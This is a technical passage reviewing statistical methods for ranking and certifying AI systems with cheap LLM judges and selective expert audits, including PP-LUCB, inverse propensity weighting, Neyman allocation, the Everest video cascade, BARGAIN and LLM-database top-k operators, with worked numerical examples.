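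*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) describes a natural way for a judge to rank models in exactly the reverse order. Suppose the judge grades yes-or-no questions by comparing the models' answers with its own, and the models are right wherever the judge is right. Any additional question a better model gets right must then be one the judge gets wrong, so the better model loses a point for it.

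### Averaging the audited cases gives the wrong answer

Auditing does not solve the problem if the user simply averages the expert's scores. Suppose AI systems C and D have the same values and average judge scores as answers C and D in the earlier example, and each handles 1,000 cases. The user audits half of the cases that the judge scored below .60 and a tenth of the others.

| System | Cases | Judge's score | Expert's score | Audit probability | Expected audits |
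|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 500 | .90 | .90 | .1 | 50 |
| C | 500 | .42 | .50 | .5 | 250 |
| D | 800 | .75 | .70 | .1 | 80 |
| D | 200 | .55 | .50 | .5 | 100 |

C's true value is .70 and D's is .66. The average expert score in the audited cases is .57 for C and .59 for D, so D seems better. Both averages are too low because the audits concentrate on cases that went badly, and C has more of those. Further audits under the same rule would not correct this bias. The judge's own averages, .66 for C and .71 for D, also rank D first.

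To correct the judge's average, we divide each audited difference Y − F by the probability of auditing that case, sum the results, divide the sum by the total number of cases, and add the result to the average.

- **System C:** The 50 audits of high-scored cases show no difference. Each of the other 250 shows a difference of .08 and counts as .08/.5 = .16. The correction is 250 × .16 / 1,000 = .04, which raises C's average from .66 to .70.
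- **System D:** Every audit shows a difference of −.05. The 80 audits with probability .1 count as −.5 each, and the 100 with probability .5 count as −.1 each. The correction is −(40 + 10)/1,000 = −.05, which lowers D's average from .71 to .66.

This works because a case with a one-in-ten chance of being audited counts ten times if it is audited, so on average it counts once. Statisticians call this inverse propensity weighting. Combining many machine predictions with a few trusted labels in this way is called prediction-powered inference.

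The user has to choose cases to audit at random, record each case's probability of selection, and keep every probability above zero. If the user never audited cases where the judge seems confident, no weighting could reveal the judge's error on them. Ao and colleagues therefore recommend a minimum audit rate within every group of cases, such as each language or type of customer, as well as overall.

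### How PP-LUCB searches

PP-LUCB ("prediction-powered lower and upper confidence bound") combines the corrected averages with LUCB, the bandit method that keeps rescoring the two items at the boundary. It repeats five steps to find the single best of K systems.

1. Calculate each system's corrected average. Build one anytime-valid interval for the judge's average and another for the correction, and add their radii. Each system gets an error probability of δ/K, split evenly between the two parts.
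2. Take the system with the highest corrected average as the leader. The challenger is the other system with the highest upper bound.
3. If the leader's lower bound is above every other system's upper bound, stop and return the leader.
4. Otherwise, run the leader and the challenger on new random cases and collect the judge's scores.
5. Choose an audit probability of at least p for each result, and let chance decide whether the expert scores it.

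All the intervals hold throughout the search with probability at least 1 − δ, so the returned system is the best one with at least that probability. This remains true even when the expert's scores arrive late, if the user widens each interval to allow for the missing scores. The extra radius is the number of pending audits divided by the product of p and the number of cases. With ten pending audits, p = .1 and 1,000 cases, it is .10.

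Step 5 does not specify the audit probabilities. Each type of case adds noise to the correction in proportion to g/π, where g is the average squared difference between judge and expert and π is the audit probability. For a fixed number of audits, the total noise is lowest when π is proportional to √g. This is called Neyman allocation, after a 1934 paper on survey sampling. If g is .25 for one type of case and .05 for another, this allocation audits cases of the first type about 2.2 times as often.

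### A low minimum audit rate makes the intervals very wide

Ao and colleagues prove that the expected cost of PP-LUCB is at most proportional to

(sum over inferior systems of ln(K/δ) / gap²) × (1/4 + 1/p²) × (c_cheap + ρ · c_costly),

where ρ is the share of cases that the user audits. The 1/4 comes from the judge's average and the 1/p² from the correction, because one audited case can count as many as 1/p times. At p = .1, the second term is 100. Halving p to .05 raises it to 400.

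The bound doesn't show that selective auditing saves money. At the paper's prices, where an audit costs 20 times as much as a judge score, the last two factors multiply to about 300 if the user audits 10% of cases and about 26 if the user audits all of them. Actual costs can be well below an upper bound, but the intervals in PP-LUCB contain the same 1/p. These intervals allow for the largest possible differences between judge and expert, even if the actual ones are small.

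In a November 2026 revision, Ao and colleagues tested these intervals on four simulated systems worth .70, .65, .55 and .50, with p = .05. The intervals contained the true values in all 1,000 runs, but after 2,000 rounds no run had stopped. The average interval was 11.11 wide, on a scale from 0 to 1. The leading system was a reasonable choice, on average .013 worse than the best, but the method was far from certifying it.

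By the revision's formula, separating the top two systems would take about 20 million cases per system, with a million audits per system even at the minimum audit rate. If the expert scored every case, the same kind of interval would need only about 12,000 cases.

Intervals based on the actual noise could do much better. Let s_F be the standard deviation of the judge's scores and s_R that of the differences. If the two are unrelated, the cost of a given precision is proportional to

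(s_F · √c_cheap + s_R · √c_costly)²

at the best audit rate, which is (s_R/s_F) · √(c_cheap/c_costly). Ao and colleagues derive a lower bound of the same form for approximately normal scores. With s_F = .3, s_R = .1 and a price ratio of 20, the best rate is 7.5%, and the user spends 72% less than if the expert scored everything. With s_R = .3, the best rate is 22% and the saving is only 25%.

### What the experiments measured

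The original version of the paper reports savings that range from 8% to 90%.

| Experiment | Comparison | Saving | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support tickets, 3 systems | Auditing 10% of cases or all of them | About 90% of audit cost | 40 of 40 |
| Simulation, 4 systems | Neyman or uniform auditing | 48–50% of total cost | Similar for both |
| Simulation, two types of case | Neyman or uniform auditing | 21.2% of total cost with g known, 7.8% with g learned | Not compared |
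| Simulation, 4 systems | Adaptive or fixed-rate auditing | About 10% of total cost | Same for both |
| Simulation, 4 systems | No audits | None | 0% |

**The 90% saving follows from the audit rate.** The ticket experiment audited a fixed 10% of cases, without Neyman allocation, so it used 90% fewer audits than auditing all the same cases. Including the price of the judge's scores reduces the saving to 85%. A user who audited every case would also probably need fewer cases, which would reduce the saving further.

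The task was also easier than it sounds. The systems had to assign priorities to support tickets, and the judge's instructions included the correct priority. All three systems were about 85% accurate. The winner led by 0.17 because the score penalized long responses, and a program could have calculated that penalty without a judge.

**The other savings depend on how unevenly the judge errs.** In the simulation with the 48–50% saving, the expert's score was either 0 or 1. The judge's score was the expert's score plus 0.1 and some noise, cut off at 0 and 1. A judge score of exactly 1 therefore almost always meant that the expert would also give 1. About half the best system's cases had a judge score of 1, so auditing them revealed almost nothing new. The test with the 10% saving used the same basic simulation, but the paper describes that test's adaptive rule only as depending on what the user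 knows before the audit.

Neyman allocation can also cost more than auditing at a fixed rate. In a test with two models that were 100% and 7% accurate, it audited 40% of cases and needed 97 steps, which cost the price of about 870 judge scores at the paper's prices. A fixed rate of 30% needed 93 steps and cost about 700 judge scores, while a fixed rate of 10% needed 183 steps but cost only about 560.

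The 0% result illustrates the theorem rather than measuring how often real judges fail. The shared bias in the basic simulation would not change the systems' order, and Ao and colleagues attribute the failure to bias that differs between systems.

The published intervals can't have produced the savings in the four-system simulation. With Neyman allocation, the simulation used the equivalent of 809 judge scores on average, including audits. Even if all of that had gone to judge scores for the top two systems, the judge's part of each interval would have had a radius of about .11, which is larger than the .10 gap between the systems before adding the much larger part for the correction. The results are therefore evidence about which systems the method chooses and how to allocate audits, but not about how much evaluation a certificate requires.

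The method also did less well on harder choices. With six language models and human votes from the MT-Bench dataset, it found the best model in 32% of 40 runs, compared with 17% for a random pick. The share rose from 20% when the method audited 5% of cases to 45% when it audited half. No run had met the stopping rule after 200 steps.

### Narrower intervals for audited averages

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that adapts to the actual noise. It uses several LLM judges and selective human audits to estimate one average, such as how often people prefer one chatbot's answers.

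The method, AAELI, audits at a uniform rate until it has at least 30 human labels. It then learns to predict the human label from the judges' scores and corrects those predictions with weighted audits. It constructs intervals by betting, as in the method of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas. The intervals remain valid even if the judges are biased or the predictions are poor, though poor predictions widen them.

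AAELI also chooses audits differently from PP-LUCB. It audits each case with probability proportional to σ, the standard deviation of the human labels among cases that look alike before the audit, subject to a minimum probability. This matters for system D, whose judge overrates every case by exactly .05. AAELI can learn this error and subtract it, after which further audits of D would reveal little. Under PP-LUCB's rule, the constant difference would remain a reason to audit. The revision by Ao and colleagues also allows learned predictions in place of raw judge scores.

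Compared with uniform auditing at a rate ρ, AAELI's rule lowers the variance by Var(σ)/ρ, provided no case's audit probability is at the minimum or maximum. Suppose human labels are as unpredictable as a coin toss (σ = .5) for half the cases and fairly predictable (σ = .1) for the rest. At ρ = .1, the part of the variance that depends on the audits falls from 1.3 to .9, or by 31%. If all cases are equally unpredictable, the rule doesn't lower the variance.

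On Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, AAELI needed about 870 human labels to reach an interval of width .10, about 21% fewer than the roughly 1,100 needed by the best competing method. To separate C from D, which are .04 apart, each interval would have to be no wider than .04. If the number of labels grows with the inverse square of the width, that takes about 5,400 labels per system, and somewhat more to make both intervals hold at once. AAELI's intervals could replace the wide ones in PP-LUCB, though Gao and colleagues don't study the choice between systems.

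### When one label can score every system

In their revision, Ao and colleagues found larger savings when one label can grade several systems. For example, an expert's label of what a customer is asking for shows which systems understood the request. An expert's rating of one system's reply can't be reused to grade the others.

They tested this on 385 banking queries with four systems (two models with two prompts each). The systems' accuracies were 94.8%, 91.4%, 86.8% and 86.0%. All four gave the same answer to 338 queries, so those queries could not affect any comparison, whatever the correct answers were. Only the other 47 needed labels.

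The aim was to certify a system within one percentage point of the best, and only the best system itself qualified. Over 400 repetitions, choosing queries at random took 222 labels on average. Choosing only from the 47 disputed queries took 27.7, and using the systems' confidence scores and earlier labels to choose among them reduced this to 24.0. Every run found the best system. Nearly all of the reduction came from checking for disagreement, which needs no judge. Each system's value was its accuracy on these queries, so the certificate doesn't cover future queries.

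### Certifying the top k systems

A top-k version of PP-LUCB needs the same intervals and ACE's stopping rule. The k systems with the highest corrected averages form the provisional top k, and the search stops when the intervals of the critical pair, i and j, satisfy L(i) ≥ U(j). Until then, the user runs both systems on more cases and audits some of the results. The proof for ACE still applies, but one costly call does not determine a system's score, so the search can return to the same pair many times.

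The check for disagreement works for any k, since queries with unanimous answers cannot affect the order of any two systems.

Both versions of the paper test only the search for a single best system, and there seems to be no published test of a top-k version. One of the original experiments shows why a top-k version would be useful. Two of six service designs tied for first at .890, and the next two scored about .875, so there was no single best design to find, but the top two were well defined. The method picked one of those two in 75% of runs when it audited 6% of cases and in 85% when it audited half. The gap of about .015 was too small to resolve reliably in 500 steps.

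### How much can a judge save on one system?

Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on what any correction of this kind can achieve. They consider a model whose answers are right or wrong, a judge that marks each one, and a random sample of answers with trusted labels. The user wants an unbiased estimate of the model's accuracy. Even with unlimited judge scores, the judge is worth no more than multiplying the number of labels by

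1 / (1 − r²),

where r is the correlation between the judge's marks and the true ones.

If the judge's marks are correct at least half the time but no more often than the model's answers, r² is at most .5. The judge then saves at most half of the labels. In experiments on MT-Bench and MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, Dorner and colleagues found larger savings only when strong models judged much weaker ones.

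The limit exists because a good model makes few mistakes, so a judge's own errors easily outnumber the mistakes it has to find. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time and the judge's marks are also 90% correct. A judge with this accuracy could simply mark every answer as right, which would save no labels. The most useful judge with this accuracy catches every wrong answer but also rejects an equal number of right ones. Its r² is .44, and each label is as informative as 1.8 labels would be without the judge. A judge with an easier task than the model, such as one that can see a reference answer, may be accurate enough that the limit doesn't apply.

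This limit applies to measuring one system to a given precision, but certifying a top-k set doesn't require the same precision for every system. If the eight letters in the running example stood for AI systems, measuring all of them well enough to separate C from D would take labels in proportion to 8 × 625 = 5,000, using the terms of LUCB's formula. LUCB's allocation is proportional to 1,404, because it soon stops measuring systems such as H. Even without a judge, that saves 72% of the labels. A judge that doubled the value of each remaining label would reduce the total to 14% of the original.

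A judge can also rule out some systems without an accurate estimate of their values. If its right-or-wrong marks are correct for at least 90% of each system's answers, its average for any system is off by at most .10. The intervals are then the same as in the original example, so F, G and H can be ruled out without further audits. Users need some audits to establish the 90% figure, unless they already know it from earlier work with the same judge.

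The limit matters most for C and D, which receive nearly all the labels. If the systems near the boundary are at least as good as the judge, the judge can at most halve the number of labels each one needs.

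## What do existing proxy and judge cascades guarantee?

Many systems pair a cheap evaluator with a costly one in a cascade. The cheap evaluator decides the cases where its confidence is high and passes the rest to the costly one. Most guarantees for cascades cover separate yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a contract relates to a certain law, but Everest, a video search system, provides a guarantee for a whole top-k set.

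### Everest puts a probability on every possible score

*Top-K Deep Video Analytics* (Lai, Han and colleagues, 2021) presents Everest, a system for answering questions such as which 50 frames of a traffic video show the most cars. The costly evaluator is an object detector that counts the cars in a frame. Accurate detectors at the time processed about five frames a second, a sixth of a typical video's frame rate. The cheap evaluator is a small neural network that Everest trains on up to 30,000 random frames from the same video, using the detector's counts as labels. For every other frame, the network gives a probability for each possible count.

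The paper's example has three frames.

| Frame | No cars | One car | Two cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .78 | .21 | .01 |
| 2 | .49 | .42 | .09 |
| 3 | .16 | .48 | .36 |

Suppose the user wants the frame with the most cars and a confidence of at least .8. Frame 3 is the best guess, with a .85 probability that neither of the other two frames has more cars. That meets the threshold, but Everest returns only frames that the detector has checked, so that users never receive a "busiest" frame with no cars in it. Everest runs the detector on frame 3 and finds no cars. Frame 3 can now be the best only if the other two frames are also empty, so the confidence falls to .78 × .49 = .38.

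In general, the confidence in the k best checked items is

the product, over all unchecked items, of P(score ≤ score of the k-th best checked item).

Everest next checks the remaining frame that would give the highest confidence on average. If it checks frame 2, it will find no cars with probability .49, one car with probability .42 and two with probability .09. The confidence would then be .78, .99 or 1, which averages .89. Checking frame 1 gives an average of only .58, so Everest checks frame 2. If that frame has a car, the search ends. If it has none, the confidence is .78, just short of the target, so Everest checks frame 1 too.

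Certifying the result with intervals would take more calls here. Each frame could have zero to two cars, so after finding one car in frame 2, the user still couldn't rule out frame 1. Everest can stop because it assigns a very low probability to two cars in frame 1. It also needs no correction for checking its confidence after every call, because if the probabilities are right, the confidence is right whenever the search stops.

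### How fast and how reliable is Everest?

Lai and colleagues tested Everest on five real videos, between 20 and 301 hours long, with k = 50 and a confidence target of .9. Everest was 16.3 to 18.3 times as fast as running the detector on every frame, counting the time to train the network. Across all their experiments, which included computer-generated traffic and dashcam footage, it was 14.3 to 20.6 times as fast.

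After training, Everest's search ran the detector on fewer than 1% of the frames. At most 1.6% of the frames in the network's own top 50 belonged there, compared with over 90% of those in Everest's. Training the network and scanning the video with it took at least 80% of the running time, so choosing the detector calls better could have made Everest only slightly faster. The confidence target also made little difference to the speed, because about 99% of the search rounds went on reaching a confidence of .5 and the remaining 1% raised it to .99.

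These results don't confirm the guarantee that all 50 frames are right with probability .9. The paper reports the share of returned frames that were right, and a set with 48 correct frames out of 50 would score 96% on that measure while failing the guarantee. In one top-10 search, two of the ten frames were wrong. A single failure is consistent with a 10% error rate. Testing the guarantee properly would require counting how often the whole set was right over many searches.

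The guarantee also depends on the network's probabilities being accurate far into the tails. With a million unchecked frames, the product reaches .9 only if the average frame has less than about one chance in 9 million of beating the k-th best. Thirty thousand training frames are too few to check whether probabilities that small are correct. Everest sets some of them to zero by cutting off each bell curve in the network's output three standard deviations from its centre. A value drawn from a full bell curve has about one chance in 740 of falling above the upper cutoff.

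Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that frames are independent. Everest approximates independence by dropping frames that look nearly identical to a neighbour, but the remaining frames can still share errors. If the network undercounts cars at night and the detector's count on one frame shows this, the estimates for all the other night frames should rise, but Everest leaves them unchanged. The guarantees in Oettershagen's setting avoid both problems because they hold for any set of true values, but they need the cheap evaluator to be unbiased.

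### Guarantees about separate decisions

*Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran, 2025) introduces BARGAIN, which uses the cheap model's confidence only to sort the records and checks with random samples how often the cheap model is right. In one version, the user sets an accuracy target T, and with probability at least 1 − δ, at least a share T of the answers match the costly model's.

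Suppose a lawyer wants to know which of 10,000 contracts relate to a certain law, and the target T is 90%. BARGAIN starts with the contracts on which the small language model is most confident. It samples some at random, runs the large model on them, and tests whether the two models agree at least 90% of the time. If they do, it extends the test to contracts with slightly lower confidence, and repeats this until the target is no longer met. It keeps the small model's answers for contracts above the final confidence cutoff and uses the large model for the rest.

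Each test uses the betting method of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas and bets that the true agreement rate is above 90%. At fair odds for 90%, staking everything multiplies the money by 1/.9 with each agreement. With δ = .05, the money must grow twentyfold, which takes 29 agreements in a row. A single disagreement would then lose everything, so the actual bets are smaller and the test usually needs more than 29 labels.

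BARGAIN's guarantee holds even if the small model's confidence is meaningless, though the method would then save few calls to the large model. On eight datasets, it reduced those calls by up to 86% more than SUPG, an earlier method that relies on a large-sample approximation. In some cases where the user had allowed a 10% failure rate, SUPG missed its target more than 75% of the time.

Other versions of BARGAIN guarantee precision (the share of returned records that match) or recall (the share of matching records that are returned), each with a fixed number of calls to the costly evaluator. Zeighami and colleagues prove that when few records match, no method can guarantee high recall without returning many wrong records. The top 100 of 10,000 items is such a case.

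All these guarantees concern agreement with the large model. If that model matches human experts on 80% of the contracts and the cascade matches the model on 95%, the cascade matches the experts on 75% to 85%.

### A guarantee of agreement with humans

*Trust or Escalate*, by Jung, Brahman and Choi (2025), calibrates LLM judges against human labels. A judge decides which of two answers is better, and passes the pair to a stronger judge if its confidence is too low. If no judge is confident enough, the method gives no verdict. With probability at least 1 − δ, humans should agree with at least a share 1 − α of the verdicts it gives. Here α is a rate of disagreement, not a shortfall in value.

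*Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (Jin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that measures the judge's confidence by prompting it five times and averaging the probabilities it gives to each answer. Each prompt includes examples of a different simulated annotator's preferences. The method then uses pairs with human labels to set a confidence threshold. It starts with a very high threshold and lowers it step by step, each time calculating an upper limit on the true rate of disagreement for the pairs above the threshold. It stops before this limit exceeds α.

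Jin and colleagues tested the method with 500 labelled pairs, a target of 85% agreement and δ = .1, so at least 90% of runs should have met the target. The table shows how many of 1,000 runs met it when the judges were Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-OSS-120B, in that order, along with the results for the paper's own method.

| Dataset | Runs that met the target, *Trust or Escalate* | Runs that met the target, new method | Pairs that received a verdict, new method |
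|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 90.8% | 94.8% | 38.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | 90.2% | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| TL;DR | 73.6% | 79.2% | 47.6% |
| HH-RLHF | 46.9% | 51.6% | 36.9% |

With weaker judges in the first two places, neither method reached 90% on any dataset.

The new method trains a small network to score confidence, using about 3,000 additional examples per dataset. Training penalises the network whenever it doesn't score a pair on which the judge disagreed with humans clearly below a pair on which the judge agreed with them. With Mistral-7B as the judge on AlpacaEval, the method lowered the share of these comparisons ranked in the wrong order from 42% to 34%. Random guessing would give 50%.

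Jin and colleagues attribute the earlier method's failures to confidence scores that don't rise steadily with human agreement. In theory, such scores should reduce the number of verdicts without breaking the guarantee. The method can choose a bad threshold only if it accepts the first bad one in the sequence, which happens with probability at most δ. Part of the shortfall could come from using three judges, each with its own chance of failure, and from measuring agreement on a limited test set. These seem unlikely to explain a success rate of 47%, so the cause remains unclear.

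### Why reliable decisions do not add up to a certified set

Suppose ten items are close to the boundary of the top k, and a cascade decides each one correctly with probability .95. If the errors are independent, all ten decisions are right with probability .95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the errors could be related in any way, the Bonferroni correction requires each decision to be right with probability .995 to guarantee that all ten are right with probability at least .95.

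An accuracy target for a whole collection is weaker still. If the question is whether an item is among the top 100 of 10,000, answering "no" every time is 99% accurate. Precision and recall targets rule this out, but even if both are 95%, five of the 100 returned items can be wrong. These errors are likely to fall near the boundary, where the cheap evaluator is least accurate.

Agreement on pairs has the same limitation. A top three chosen from eight answers is right only if each of the three beats each of the other five, which makes 15 comparisons. A judge that was right on each one independently with probability .85 would get all 15 right only 9% of the time. Most of these comparisons are easy, so a real judge would do better, but we can't tell how much better from a guaranteed average of 85%. *Trust or Escalate* also gives no verdict on many pairs, and close pairs such as C and D are the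 most likely to go without one.

A more basic difficulty is that membership in the top k depends on the other items. If a ninth answer worth .75 joined the eight, C would drop out of the top three. A yes-or-no filter needs a fixed cutoff, but the user doesn't know the right one, t*, until they have found the k-th best item. For the eight answers, a cutoff of .68 returns A, B and C, but .75 returns only two answers and .60 returns four.

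Lai and colleagues tried this approach as an alternative to Everest. They used an existing filter to find all frames above a cutoff and then took the top 50. Even with the best cutoff for each video, chosen by hand, this was about as slow as running the detector on every frame. The filter was good at finding frames with any cars, but not those with more than ten.

### Do the promised savings materialise?

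*Cascadeability and the Realization Gap* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) benchmarks four cascades on ten yes-or-no questions about 254,369 documents, such as whether a court opinion reverses a lower court's ruling. The target was 95% agreement with the costly model, with δ = .05. The table shows the results with Qwen 3.6 27B as the costly model.

| System | Costly calls avoided, on average | Runs that met the target |
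|---|---|---|
| LOTUS | 83% | 982 of 1,000 |
| Task Cascade | 79% | 8 of 10 |
| ScaleDoc | 51% | 850 of 1,000 |
| BARGAIN | 49% | 988 of 1,000 |

LOTUS, a database system from *Semantic Operators* (2024), uses SUPG's approach in its filter. ScaleDoc trains a small network for each question, and Task Cascade has an AI agent write a series of simpler questions.

On average, LOTUS avoided far more costly calls than BARGAIN and met the target almost as often, but on a set of long legal contracts it met the target in only 87 of 100 runs. BARGAIN met it in all 100, though it avoided only 11% of the costly calls there. The two systems use nearly the same cheap scores, and with ideal cutoffs they could have avoided almost the same number of calls. BARGAIN avoided fewer partly because it was adapted for the benchmark to use symmetric cutoffs for "yes" and "no", and partly because 95% agreement was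 required among the documents that the small model decides. If the small model decides half of the documents at that rate and the large model decides the rest, overall agreement is 97.5%, which is more than the user asked for.

A cascade also saves a smaller share of the cost than its share of avoided calls. The small Qwen model costs 28% as much per input token as the large one, and it has to read every document. A cascade that avoids half of the large model's calls therefore saves only about 22% of the reading cost, before the cost of calibration. Task Cascade cost between 2.9 and 12.3 times as much as using the large model for everything, mostly because of the cost of building the cascade. ScaleDoc was cheaper than the large model on all ten questions but faster on only three.

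The savings depended heavily on how hard the documents were. Hou and colleagues built collections of easy documents, on which the costly model was most confident, and hard ones, on which it was least confident. With ideal cutoffs, every system could have avoided over 95% of the costly calls on the easy documents but less than 35% on the hard ones. Items near a top-k boundary probably resemble the hard documents, so savings on ordinary filtering are a poor guide to savings on certification.

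Kim, Catheland and Ailamaki (2026) think the safety margins are too wide. *Fast LLM-Based Semantic Filtering* adds a margin only where there are few labelled documents, not where the cheap model itself is uncertain. This change and a better cheap model made filtering 1.6 to 2.0 times as fast as the best earlier method on each of three collections. The method met a 90% accuracy target on 95% of the queries. They estimate that a further speed-up of 4 to 20 times may be possible.

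### Judges that make the same mistakes

These benchmarks treat the costly model's answers as correct. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) instead compares cascades' grades with human labels on nine sets of graded work, including student essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies. The first stage was Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted grade and writes no text. Jev passed uncertain cases to GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

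Rao and Callison-Burch chose each cascade's confidence threshold on half of the data and measured its accuracy on the other half. On six of the nine sets, the cascade was less accurate than the best single judge, by 0.1 to 7.3 percentage points. The largest gain was 1.5 points. Even when they chose and tested the threshold on the same data, which favors the cascade, the gain never exceeded 2.0 points with these judges in their standard setup.

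A cascade can be more accurate than its second judge only on cases that the first judge keeps and gets right but the second would get wrong. There were few such cases because the judges made the same mistakes. When Jev was most confident but gave the wrong grade on a scale, the LLM judges gave the same wrong grade 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent. Replacing the second judge with a more expensive model from the same company did not solve this.

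On seven of the nine sets, a cascade matched the best LLM judge at less than half its cost. This held on only four sets when the LLM judges graded all criteria at once, which made them cheaper to run. The tests used data the researchers had already collected, so a live cascade could cost somewhat more.

A second LLM is a doubtful choice of costly evaluator for a top-k set if the goal is to match human judgment, because the two judges can share mistakes. The cascade would pass C and D to the second judge, which might well repeat the first judge's error, and the cascade would then certify the wrong answer.

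### Top-k operators in language-model databases

Several databases now let users sort or select records by a description in plain language, such as the 20 papers most relevant to a project. *Access Paths for Efficient Ordering with Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes systems in which a language model scores each record from those in which it compares records. Scoring works well for facts, such as athletes' heights, and comparison tends to work better for judgments about text. Scoring on a coarse scale can also produce ties at the cutoff. If a model grades 10,000 reviews from 1 to 5 and 400 get a 5, any choice of the top 100 from those 400 is arbitrary.

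LOTUS's standard method picks a record as a pivot, has the model compare every other record with it, and repeats the process on the group that contains the boundary. Faster methods must give results close to the standard method's, with a probability that the user sets. The guarantee is therefore relative to what the standard method would return with the same model, not to the true top k. Even the standard result can depend on the choice of pivot, because the model's comparisons can be inconsistent. If it ranks P above Q, Q above R, and R above P, no order of the three agrees with all its comparisons.

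*LISTK* (Shin, Chang and Nargesian, 2026) makes fewer calls by having a specialised model rank a short list of documents each time. By the paper's formulas, finding the best of 10,000 documents takes about 25,000 comparisons with LOTUS's method but only about 526 calls with lists of 20. Each call is longer, but the total input, counting repeats, falls from 50,000 documents to about 10,500. In the paper's tests, the system took about half as long as earlier methods, with almost no loss of accuracy.

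ListK lets the user set a recall target and chooses the fastest plan that should meet it if the model's rankings are correct. The target matters because one step splits documents into random groups and keeps only the best few from each. Suppose it splits the eight answers into two groups of four and keeps the best two from each. A, B and C land in the same group one time in seven, and C is then lost even if the model ranks every list perfectly. The recall target limits losses caused by this random grouping.

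Neither system's guarantee covers the model's errors. If the model always wrongly ranks D above C, both systems can return A, B and D and still meet their guarantees.
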